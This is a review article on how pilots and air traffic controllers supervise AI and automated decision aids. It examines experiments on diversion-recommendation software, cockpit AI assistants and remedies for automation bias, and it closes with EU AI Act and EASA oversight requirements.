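Pilots have tried AI assistants in simulators and on a few real flights, but the most informative experiment on supervision used a system without machine learning. The researchers knew in advance what its advice would overlook and recorded how many pilots followed the advice anyway. Most reports on the newer assistants instead give pilots' ratings, the developers' conclusions or a list of what the researchers set out to measure.

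### Choosing where to divert

A crew may divert to another airport because a passenger is ill or the planned destination has closed. Many airlines teach crews to make such decisions with a method called FOR-DEC: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Software that recommends an airport supplies the decision first, so a pilot may reason backwards from it instead of starting with the facts. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared such software with a tool that helps pilots assess the surrounding airports throughout the flight.

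They tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, nearly all of them first officers, in a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320. A tablet showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival. Each pilot used one of four versions:

- the plain table, available only once the emergency began;
- the table with up to three recommended airports, also only in an emergency;
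- hints, which marked possible problems at each airport in yellow or red from normal flight onwards, without recommending any airport;
- hints during normal flight, followed by recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. It rated each airport on criteria such as fuel and crosswind, multiplied each rating by a weight and added the results. Traffic was not one of the criteria, so how busy an airport was did not affect its score. The researchers told pilots that the system used only what the table showed, and encouraged them to consider anything they would on a real flight.

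The missing criterion mattered in the last of three scenarios. Hamburg closed about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and Hanover had filled up in the real event the scenario was based on. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of space.

| Version (8 pilots each) | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Went elsewhere because of traffic | Went elsewhere for other reasons |
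|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Hints | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover six times as often as those with the plain table. If recommendations made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would appear about 2% of the time. But the groups were so small that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39. Neither version with hints differed significantly from the plain table. The drop from six pilots to three when hints came before the recommendations could easily be chance, so the experiment gives only weak support for adding hints.

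Zhang and colleagues concluded that recommendations made pilots less likely to think beyond the limits of the system. The pilots' reasons suggest a slightly different account, in which recommendations mattered most to pilots who had already overlooked traffic, although the numbers are small. Across the two versions with recommendations, 7 of 16 pilots rejected Hanover because of traffic, compared with 8 of 16 who had no recommendations. The other nine pilots who saw recommendations all chose Hanover. Of the other eight who saw none, three chose Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer, and so avoided the crowded airport by luck.

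The hints could also mislead pilots, even though they did not recommend anything. Berlin's runway was slightly wet. Pilots with the plain table dismissed this in a few words or did not mention it. The hints marked it in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runway safe. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

### What time pressure did to the decision

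Earlier experiments found that people checked automation less when they were busy. But time pressure cannot explain the choice of Hanover, because the Hamburg closure was the least urgent of the three scenarios. Pilots compared their options at length, and no version made them significantly faster. They had also seen the system give acceptable advice in two emergencies by then, so they already had some trust in it before its first serious oversight.

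In the most urgent scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to object, because four pilots in an earlier discussion had wanted to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. They included seven of the eight pilots with the plain table. Without that group for comparison, the researchers might have mistaken a sensible choice for overreliance.

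After an engine failure near Geneva, pilots with recommendations, hints or both decided on average 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the plain table. In the medical emergency, pilots given recommendations decided about 82 seconds sooner if they had seen hints beforehand, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Several of the pilots who had seen hints had already picked Casablanca and took the recommendation as confirmation, while those who had not seen hints had to check it first.

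A few pilots edited the criteria to see how the recommendations changed, and those who got the system to recommend their favoured airport felt confirmed in their choice. But agreement with the system isn't always independent confirmation. If a pilot relaxes the crosswind limit until Berlin ranks first, the new ranking mostly reflects the pilot's own preference.

Pilots worked alone in the experiment and did not have to fly the diversion. On a real flight, a second pilot might have thought of the traffic, although two-person crews also showed automation bias in the older engine-fire experiments. Controllers would probably have warned the crew about Hanover eventually, perhaps after the crew had lost time and fuel on the detour.

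The experiment may also understate the difficulty of supervising a learned system, whose developers might not know which factors it neglects.

### Follow-up work on diversion

Later German studies of diversion tools have concentrated on whether pilots find them useful. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed a tool to 14 pilots with an average of about 15,600 flying hours. In one exercise, a jammed rudder reduced the maximum crosswind for landing to 15 knots, and the tool recalculated which runways were suitable. It ranked airports with a formula that gave equal weight to distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind, spare runway length and forecast storm clouds. The pilots took part by video call and could not operate the software themselves. They rated it favourably overall, but we can't tell from those ratings whether they would have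 noticed a bad ranking.

*DLR Project NICo* reports that a tablet version also received favourable ratings. It takes the pilots' low workload as evidence that the tool reduces workload, but their workload may have been low because the scenario was easy. Ternus (2024) tested another pilot adviser in an A320 simulator with 18 pilots, who found it easy to use and were willing to use it.

These results are useful to designers because a tool that pilots dislike is unlikely to help them. But 30 of the 32 pilots in the diversion experiment said the main benefit was a quick overview of the information, which even the plain table provided. Pilots may therefore rate a tool with recommendations highly for reasons that have little to do with the recommendations.

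### Assistants for more of the flight

The European research project JARVIS has developed an assistant called AIR-DA, built by Collins Aerospace and Boeing, that uses several AI algorithms to support pilots from taxiing to landing. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator between 29 September and 30 October 2025. DLR (2025) describes three situations, which each pilot flew once with the assistant and once without:

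| Phase of flight | What AIR-DA did |
|---|---|
| Taxi and take-off | Followed the radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances |
| Cruise | Supported situation awareness and decisions |
| Approach to the destination | Helped prepare for arrival and landing |

The researchers tracked where pilots looked, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, assessed their workload and situation awareness, and asked how much they trusted the assistant. DLR gives no results for any of these measures, and CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an EU summary of the same trial, describes the data as still under evaluation. CORDIS also lists a validation report for each of the project's three planned solutions, and these reports may contain the results.

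Errors are easiest to count during taxiing, because researchers can check them against the recording of the controller's instruction. If the assistant displayed a clearance to cross a runway when the controller had told the crew to stop short of it, researchers could see whether the pilot noticed. Decisions in cruise are harder to score. A pilot might choose a different airport with the assistant than without it, but researchers would still have to judge which choice was better. Neither public account mentions researchers deliberately adding errors to the assistant's output.

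DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes how another European project, DARWIN, tested its digital co-pilot on four flights in a four-seat light aircraft with simulated emergencies. DLR's *DARWIN* says the trials confirmed that the system reduces workload, improves situation awareness and can safely support future airline operations with fewer pilots, but it gives no figures. Four flights can show that equipment works outside a laboratory, but they are far too few to assess rare failures, which are the main worry when a pilot flies alone. The evidence for DLR's own Virtual Co-Pilot is similar. Fourteen airline pilots tried it in a simulator, and DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) quotes a statement that the study showed great potential to reduce workload.

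SafeTEAM, another research project, came closer to a useful test of performance with an assistant that helps pilots decide whether to continue a landing approach. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or descending too steeply near the ground, the rules usually require the crew to go around (climb away and try again), but crews often continue anyway. The project tested the assistant with several airline pilots in a simulator at the Technical University of Munich and reported a safety benefit, particularly in getting pilots to go around when they should.

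Whether pilots go around is a better measure than a workload rating, because the rules define when they should. The crew of Asiana 214, whose engines were at idle at 500 feet above the ground, might have benefited from such an assistant. But pilots could come to treat its silence as permission to land. To test this, researchers would need to include approaches in which the assistant wrongly stays silent, and compare the pilots' decisions with those of pilots without an assistant.

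Asking pilots how they would behave is a poor substitute for observing them. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. All were open to AI in principle, but worried that it would add work when a situation exceeded its abilities. None reported difficulty in monitoring existing automation. Yet one said that "if any value deviated from normality, there would be a warning anyway", which suggests that he relied on the alerts to catch problems.

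Surveys have the same limitation on a larger scale. In a survey published by EASA (2025), aviation professionals rated their acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI at an average of 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one. They also worried about losing skills. Regulators can learn from these answers what people fear, but not which errors pilots will miss.

### Help during a startle

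The HAIKU project has built two cockpit prototypes, both at a relatively early stage. One helps a crew choose a new route and airport based on factors such as runway length, fuel and passengers' connections. The crew can negotiate with it and makes the final decision. The other helps a pilot flying alone who has just been startled. Being startled usually disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. The prototype directs the pilot to the instruments needed to resolve the emergency, while the pilot stays in charge.

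Licensed pilots took part in simulations with HAIKU prototypes. As with the project's tower assistant, the paper used the simulations mainly to test its design requirements, not to measure performance.

The startle assistant makes sense. A pilot who cannot decide where to look may lose control of the aircraft within those 20 seconds, and showing them the right instrument could help without taking over any control. But the assistant could also point to the wrong instrument. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, a display that highlighted conflicts led people to miss far more of them when it failed. A startled pilot would be even less able to search the other instruments.

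The airspeed readings on Air France 447 were wrong at first. An assistant that relied on them could have directed the crew's attention to false information at a critical moment. It would need a way to detect inconsistent readings, such as comparing the airspeed sensors with one another and with the aircraft's pitch and engine power. In a trial, researchers could make one sensor fail after the startling event and measure how long pilots took to stop following the assistant.

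### Cameras that find traffic and runways

Machine learning suits camera-based detection because engineers cannot easily write rules for what an aircraft or a runway looks like in every light. A traffic detector can mark another aircraft on a screen or announce where it is. A runway detector can outline the runway and estimate the aircraft's position relative to it.

The independent checks available to a pilot depend on the task and the weather. A pilot alerted to traffic can look outside or check a display of aircraft that transmit their positions. A glider that transmits nothing does not appear on that display, so the pilot can check the camera only by looking outside. Near a runway, pilots can compare the camera's guidance with satellite navigation, radio guidance or the lights beside the runway. In fog, the camera and the pilot may both lose sight of the runway, so looking outside is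 no longer an independent check.

Suppose a camera finds 95% of nearby aircraft, and a pilot without it sees 60%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss

5% × 40% = 2%.

If the pilot relied on the camera and searched less, spotting only 20% of aircraft unaided, the pilot and camera together would miss 5% × 80% = 4% of aircraft. That is twice as many as before, but still far fewer than the 40% the pilot would miss alone.

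However, it is optimistic to assume that the detector and the pilot miss aircraft independently. A small aircraft against haze is hard for both the camera and the pilot to see, so they may miss the same ones. Tests on recorded video can measure how often the detector misses such aircraft, but not how much pilots reduce their own search. To measure that, researchers need to record where pilots look while using the detector, and include some aircraft that it fails to mark.

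Pilots also need time to react. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each would close a gap of two nautical miles in 30 seconds. Pilots would use some of that time to find the marked aircraft outside, and after a false detection they would waste the same time looking for an aircraft that isn't there.

### Language models in the cockpit

A language model can answer a pilot's question in ordinary words, so the pilot does not have to search a manual. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) built an assistant at Stanford University that uses live flight-simulator data, the weather and the aircraft's documents. It retrieves relevant passages from manuals and regulations, which the language model uses to write a recommendation.

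This method can reduce invented answers, but the software may still retrieve the wrong passage, or the model may misstate the right one. A pilot who can see the passage can catch a misstatement by reading it, but would need to know the aircraft or the procedure to recognise a wrong passage.

A fighter-pilot assistant that runs without an internet connection was also relatively weak at choosing passages. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force pilots rated it on a scale of 1 to 5. Clarity and correct terminology each scored 4.33, while the relevance of the retrieved material scored 3.67. That gap is only two points when the three pilots' ratings are added up, so it is at most a hint that the assistant was better at wording answers than at finding relevant material. All three pilots gave the speed of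 the answers the top mark.

A language model's mistake could be especially serious if it gives the procedure for the wrong aircraft. After an engine failure in a single-engine Cessna, the pilot normally has to glide to a landing, while in a twin-engine Piper the pilot may be able to shut down the failed engine and continue on the other. The wrong answer could still be fluent and internally consistent. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Such tests can measure how often a model gets a procedure wrong, but only an experiment with pilots can show how many of those errors they would miss.

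Stanford and the US Air Force Test Pilot School may have run the most substantial trial so far. According to FlightGlobal, 24 test pilot students flew a Learjet 25 business jet through safety scenarios with and without an AI copilot. The researchers wanted to measure how the copilot affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose ambiguous failures. They used a simulator for scenarios too dangerous to fly, such as cascading failures. Beach (2026) reported in January that the researchers were still analysing the results and had built a new version of the copilot that talks to pilots and can process images.

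Ambiguous failures are a good choice because pilots cannot diagnose them by matching one warning light to one checklist. The trial would be most informative about supervision if the copilot sometimes gave a wrong diagnosis.

*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) mentions more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit software, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* describes Airbus's plans after its May agreement with Mistral, the French AI developer. At EASA's September conference, the Spanish company Kairós presented a decision aid based on FOR-DEC. According to Ryan, the company says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that crews will be able to trace the software's reasoning. The nine pilots who chose Hanover after the system recommended it also made the decision themselves, and the researchers had told them which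 factors the system considered.

Published experiments in which a language model gives pilots wrong answers are hard to find, but researchers could use the Hanover scenario to run one. They could give one group of pilots an answer that omits a critical step, give another the correct answer and let a third use only the manual, then count how many pilots in each group carried out the step. If pilots using the manual also missed it, the procedure might be at fault.

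## Do explanations, training and interface design reduce overreliance?

Nine pilots followed the diversion software's advice to go to Hanover even though they had been told which factors it considered. Other remedies are meant to make people check more often, make each check easier, or help people form their own view to compare with the advice. A good remedy reduces acceptance of wrong advice without taking too much time or making people reject too much good advice. Few experiments have measured both the benefit and these drawbacks.

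### Explanations for controllers

A controller who knows why a system proposes a turn might notice when the reason is bad. As part of the European project ARTIMATION, Hurter, Degas and colleagues studied how explanations affected 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work at control centres (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*).

The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which does not learn from data. It starts with many possible sets of routes and scores each on how long any conflicts last, how long the routes are and how many turns they need. It keeps mostly the best sets, alters and combines them, and repeats the process. Nobody writes the particular solution it reaches, so it needs explaining almost as much as a learned function does. The researchers showed its solutions in three ways:

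- a "black box" display, with only the proposed routes, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft;
- a heat map, which added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts;
- a storyboard, which showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest safe moment to act.

Participants watched traffic for 45 seconds, studied the advice for up to a minute, drew the solution they wanted and answered questions. They rated the black box as more acceptable than either explanation. In interviews, all 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Some participants warned that the heat map could hide important information on the radar screen.

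The time it takes to read an explanation is a serious drawback in air traffic control, because two airliners approaching head-on can cover the minimum separation distance in 20 seconds. Hurter and colleagues recommended omitting explanations when controllers must decide quickly and using them in training, planning and reviews of past events.

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the heat map. Their participants were apparently the same people as in the ARTIMATION paper, since both papers describe 11 experts with an average age of 41 and 10 students with an average age of 22. This analysis compared only the heat map and the black box. The researchers estimated workload from the brain's electrical activity, using the ratio of a rhythm that tends to rise with mental effort to one that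 tends to fall. Estimated workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), but the choice of display explained only about 1.6% of the variation.

The later paper also reported that people were more willing to use the system with the heat map (p = 0.048), whereas the earlier paper reported a preference for the black box. Both papers combined the same two questions, about whether participants liked the interface and wanted to use the tool in future. The later paper's statistical test can show that answers differed between the displays, but not which display people favoured. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, the willingness result is poor evidence for either display. Both p-values are also weak for a study with four main outcomes, since a strict correction would require values below 0.0125.

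Neither study tested how participants responded to wrong advice. The researchers could have done so easily, because participants drew their own solutions after seeing the system's. Including a few unsafe proposals would have shown who copied them and whether the heat map helped.

*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (ATCOs are air traffic control officers) notes that earlier explanations, often based on researchers' intuitions, had worked no better than giving none. In MAHALO, more transparency did not raise acceptance overall. According to research summarised by Cartocci and colleagues, controllers find explanations most valuable when they have to document a decision or when the advice conflicts with their own judgement. Showing explanations only in those cases would save time. But a controller who has not yet formed a judgement will see no conflict with the advice, and may be the most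 likely to follow mistaken advice.

### Explanations for pilots

Pilots have been keener on explanations, at least when they had time to read them. Ternus gave eighteen pilots an advisory system that reported matters such as strong crosswinds and runway closures. Only nine of them also got explanatory pages, which gave the source of each message, the system's confidence and details of conditions at each airport.

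The two groups' scores on the trust scales did not differ significantly. On one seven-point scale, the average for the second flight was 4.67 with the pages and 4.37 without. The groups did differ on one trust question for that flight: pilots with the pages felt more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately, averaging 3.78 out of 5 against 2.67. Seven of the nine pilots in each group said they preferred more explanatory detail.

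Several pilots forgot they could click on a message for details and used the details page only after a reminder. An explanation that appears only after a click does not interrupt pilots, but it does little for those who see no reason to doubt the message. Pilots valued the data source most, and several wanted a link to the original report. They were less sure how to use the confidence level.

Ternus wrote the adviser's messages by hand and did not test how pilots responded to wrong ones. The similar trust in the two groups therefore does not show whether overreliance changed. Pilots could become better at spotting a system's mistakes while trusting it just as much overall, and the questionnaires would not measure that improvement.

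### How a good explanation can support bad advice

An explanation often comes from the same data and calculations as the advice, so it may contain the same error. Suppose a system uses incorrect wind data and proposes a turn that will bring two aircraft too close together. If it justifies the turn by predicting that they will pass seven miles apart, that prediction uses the same incorrect data. The controller sees a clear explanation that matches the advice, even though both are wrong.

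Whether explanations help depends on whether they look less convincing when the advice is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong, that any check reveals an error, and that a controller without explanations checks half of the advice at random. With explanations, the controller checks only the advice whose explanation is unconvincing:

| Explanations | Advice checked | Errors caught | Errors missed |
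|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 25 | 25 |
| Convincing for 90% of right and 90% of wrong advice | 100 | 5 | 45 |
| Convincing for 90% of right and 30% of wrong advice | 130 | 35 | 15 |

In the second row, the explanations don't help the controller identify wrong advice, but they remove the reason to check. In the third, the controller checks far less advice than without explanations and still catches more errors. If the controller rejects only the errors caught, acceptance will be 97.5% without explanations, 99.5% with the uninformative ones and 96.5% with the informative ones. Acceptance would therefore be highest with the uninformative explanations, which are the most dangerous because the controller catches the fewest errors.

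Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, none of them listed under civil aviation. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions or reduce automation bias. One experiment gave 92 radiologists heat maps that marked suspicious areas on breast scans. It found no significant overall difference between its groups, but the maps improved accuracy when the AI was right and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas. Something similar happened when Bowden's conflict highlighting failed.

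In the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, complex explanations added to people's mental load, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Offering several types of explanation did not help people recognise errors. The most encouraging result came from an experiment in which 731 people solved mazes with AI advice. Explanations could reduce overreliance there, but only under certain conditions, such as when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use.

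This result suggests that an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than redoing the task. A small diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict might do this for a proposed heading, especially if separate software drew it from the radar data. A list of the factors that most influenced a neural network probably would not, because the controller would still have to work out whether the turn was safe. EASA's definition of explainability requires appropriate detail and timing, which seems to allow such a brief display.

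### Letting people meet failures in training

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared telling people that a system can fail with letting them see it fail. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. Some participants experienced wrong diagnoses in training, while the others were only told that the aid might be wrong.

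The researchers recorded which readings participants looked at before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. The needed readings served as the standard of proper checking that Moray and Inagaki had called for. Participants who had experienced failures during training checked more, but still not enough. Participants who later followed a wrong diagnosis had generally checked less than those who rejected it. With 24 participants, the experiment gives better evidence that the training increased checking than that it prevented commission errors.

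Training of this kind lets people experience the aid's first failure in a simulator, where it does no harm. It may also change what they expect from the aid in a way that a warning does not. But the lesson could fade as they use a reliable system. Suppose that a controller sees five errors in 50 pieces of advice during training, then 1,000 correct pieces in the first ten shifts at work. If the controller gives every case equal weight, the expected error rate will fall from 10% to about 0.5%, or 5 in 1,050. By the earlier calculation of how often to check, a sensible supervisor would then wait more than four times as long between checks. Regular refreshers might therefore matter as much as the first course.

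Seeing too many failures early can also put people off a useful system. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 116 people in which those who met a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors later but underestimated what it could do. People who met its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Trainers could reduce the problem by showing both when the system works and when it fails, so that trainees learn to tell the situations apart.

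Training people on a system's errors is harder when the system is a learned function, because trainers can only reproduce errors that somebody has found. They could start with errors from testing and service, and choose new examples after each update. They would also need to include cases in which the system wrongly gives no advice. Skitka's training about automation bias reduced only commission errors in students. Practising with wrong advice may not teach anyone to search when there is no advice.

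A simple warning may still be worth giving because it takes almost no effort. In a study of 93 people who selected job candidates with an AI tool, participants who knew it could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. In another study, however, feedback meant to calibrate trust did not help 160 students recognise wrong recommendations while managing simulated uncrewed vehicles.

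### Teaching pilots to monitor the flight path

Airlines can also teach monitoring as a skill. The Flight Safety Foundation, in *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), advised crews to identify the parts of a flight where a deviation would be most likely or most dangerous, and to keep other work out of those periods. For example, a pilot might set up the computer for the approach before starting down instead of while levelling off. This fits the attention account of complacency because it removes a competing task from those periods instead of just telling the pilot to pay more attention.

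Few controlled experiments have tested such training. In *Training Monitoring Skills in Helicopter Pilots* (2014), Potter, Blickensderfer and Boquet gave some pilots an online course on monitoring and others an unrelated activity, then observed them in a simulator. The pilots who took the course did better, which is encouraging because an online course is cheap. But they flew soon after taking it, so the experiment did not test whether they would still monitor well after months of uneventful flights.

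The emphasis of training also matters. Some airlines in the PARC/CAST review had stressed mode awareness so much that their pilots neglected the flight path. A course on supervising a machine-learning adviser could have the same effect if it taught crews to study confidence scores and explanations at the expense of speed and height.

### Making people answer for their decisions

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look for evidence before they make it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested the effect of accountability on students in the same kind of simulated flight as in their earlier work. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for other aspects of performance did not have the same benefit.

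An employer who wants careful checking should therefore not judge people mainly on speed. If an air traffic service reviews controllers' delays but not how they handled automated advice, controllers have good reason to accept plausible suggestions quickly.

The result with students has not carried over well to other groups. Attempts to increase accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots in Mosier's research, perhaps because professional pilots already expect to answer for their decisions. In the job-selection study, stressing responsibility also had no significant effect on checking. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support, but their review covered only studies published since 2015, so it did not include the experiment with students. Airlines still have little reason to depend on accountability, given the evidence from professionals.

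Accountability may also lead controllers to reject too much advice if they expect more blame for following wrong advice than for rejecting good advice. It can't help people check advice when they lack the information to do so. A manager with no independent forecast, for example, can't verify a congestion warning, however strict the review afterwards.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants do tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together in three half-hour sessions, with the engine monitoring automated. In the middle of the second session, some participants did the engine monitoring by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed.

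Every group was poor at detecting automation failures during the first 40 minutes. After doing the task manually for ten minutes, participants detected significantly more failures than those whose automation had run throughout. The result was similar whether the researchers returned the task to everyone in the group or only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The second method spares people who are already monitoring well, but it only works if the system can detect when someone has missed a failure.

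Manual work probably makes people look at the gauges again and reminds them what a fault looks like. It also interrupts the long run of success that makes checking seem pointless. It is one of the few remedies with direct evidence on omission errors. It took only ten minutes of a 90-minute experiment, but nobody knows how often a professional would need to repeat it.

For controllers, the system could hide its proposed headings for ten minutes while continuing to calculate them. The controllers would practise finding solutions, and researchers could compare their decisions with the system's. But the service would need to choose a quiet period and make the change obvious, because a controller who thought the system was still giving advice might wait for its alerts. If the sector had more traffic than people could handle alone, the service could not safely return the task to them.

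### Showing evidence instead of commands

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared displays that describe the situation and leave the decision to the pilot with displays that give a command. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had a display that reported where the ice was, nine had one that told them what to do, and nine had no aid. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require different responses, so a wrong diagnosis could be dangerous.

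Both the situation display and the command display helped pilots when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, and the harm was greatest with commands. Sarter and Schroeder therefore favoured situation displays unless an aid was perfectly reliable. With these displays, pilots must choose the action themselves, which takes time and skill. That would suit TCAS poorly, because both crews have to choose compatible manoeuvres within seconds.

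Designers can also show the underlying data beside the advice. People need these data to check the advice, but showing them is not enough to prevent overreliance. The students in Skitka's experiment had gauges that were always right and still followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. The prominence of the data may affect whether people use them. In the job-selection study, people who saw a single overall score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores, although their decisions were not significantly worse.

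For a diversion, the display might put the latest weather report, its time and the remaining fuel next to the recommended airport. That would help a pilot notice an old report or a small fuel margin. It would not have revealed the crowding at Hanover, because neither the recommendation nor the table included traffic, so the pilot also has to know what the display leaves out.

### Showing how confident the system is

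A confidence display can help people choose what to check when they cannot check everything. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested one with 30 instructor pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. The pilots used a decision aid, modelled on a neural network, that helped them detect and handle icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest also saw its confidence change during each flight.

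Pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing over 28 approaches each. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The evidence for this remedy is unusually good because it includes pilots' actions in a simulator, not just their opinions. This is also one of the closest tests so far of supervising a learned system in the cockpit.

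The benefit of showing an aid's confidence depends on that confidence falling when the aid is likely to be wrong. Neural networks can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and the display would then discourage people from checking when they most need to. Confidence information is also less effective in some other settings. According to Romeo and Conti, in a study of 199 people choosing ingredients for meals, those who saw the AI's uncertainty followed more of its wrong advice than those who had to think before using it.

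### Asking for the person's judgement first

Cognitive forcing measures are meant to make people think before they accept advice. The meal study tested three such measures, which withheld the advice until people had decided for themselves, made them wait for it, or made them ask to see it. Together, these measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice compared with explanations or uncertainty displays, while performance was similar when the advice was right. Participants preferred the simpler displays because the forcing measures were more demanding. People who enjoy mentally demanding work also benefited more, so some people who need help may not benefit even if the average improves.

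People who make their own judgement first can compare it with the AI's advice and look again if the two disagree. In another experiment in the review, people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before making their own. But when cardiologists and radiologists judged first, they sometimes held on to a wrong opinion, or trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them. They were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's advice first, even though wrong advice then influenced them more.

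The diversion experiment came closest to testing this order in aviation. It gave some pilots hints before recommendations, but its groups were too small to show whether that helped, and the pilots did not have to commit to an airport before seeing the software's choice.

If a controller had to choose a heading before seeing the system's every time, the controller would do all the original work and then have to compare two answers, which would remove most of the benefit of an adviser. A service could instead ask for the controller's heading first on a sample of the less urgent conflicts. Conflicts with less than a minute to run should be exempt. With 30 pieces of advice an hour and a sample of one in ten, the controller would make three extra judgements an hour. This would not directly protect the other 27 decisions, but it might keep the controller in practice and reveal growing agreement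 with bad advice.

### A list of 165 requirements

Most products will need several of these measures, which can interfere with each other. A confidence score takes up space that a controller may need for radar data, and a forced judgement may delay an urgent warning. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, from the HAIKU project, lists 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. The list is meant to help designers consider these problems before they build the system.

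Design teams applied the list to three HAIKU prototypes: the startle, diversion and remote-tower assistants. The exercise suggested that teams find the list acceptable and can use it for systems with different amounts of autonomy and at different stages of design. Using it early helps because a way to reject advice, if missing, is much easier to add to a prototype than to a certified product. But nobody compared prototypes built with and without the list, so it is not known whether meeting all 165 requirements reduces users' errors or keeps users checking the system.

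| Remedy | Error it mainly addresses | Strength of evidence | Tested with a learned system in aviation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Commission | Mixed, and they can increase the error | Yes for acceptance, in MAHALO, but not with deliberately wrong advice |
| Experiencing failures in training | Too little checking, commission | Moderate for checking, from a small laboratory experiment | No |
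| Training in flight-path monitoring | Omission | Limited, and little is known about lasting effects | No |
| Accountability | Omission and commission | Positive in students, no clear effect in pilots | No |
| Periodic return of the task | Omission | Moderate, from a laboratory experiment | No |
| Evidence instead of commands | Commission | Moderate, from pilots in a simulator | No |
| Changing confidence display | Commission | Moderate, from pilots in a simulator | Partly, with an aid modelled on a neural network |
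| Judgement before advice | Commission | Moderate outside aviation, with some harmful effects | No |
| The 165 requirements | Omission and commission | Useful to designers, but no measured effect on errors | Applied to AI prototypes, without counting users' errors |

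## What do regulators require, and how can the human role be tested?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

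Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard against it. In Mosier's study, the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning knew that one warning was not enough to diagnose a fire. A manufacturer could cover awareness in one page of a manual, but training about the bias made no difference to the airline crews that Mosier tested later. Testing whether people can oversee a system effectively requires watching them do it when the system is wrong.

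### From the AI Act to aviation rules

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to aircraft and air traffic systems indirectly, through Article 108, which amended the EU's main aviation law, the Basic Regulation. The European Commission must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component.

EASA proposed the technical detail in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It sets specifications for the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers, and EASA hopes to extend them to other areas. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications apply to Level 1 and Level 2 systems and include guidance on human factors.

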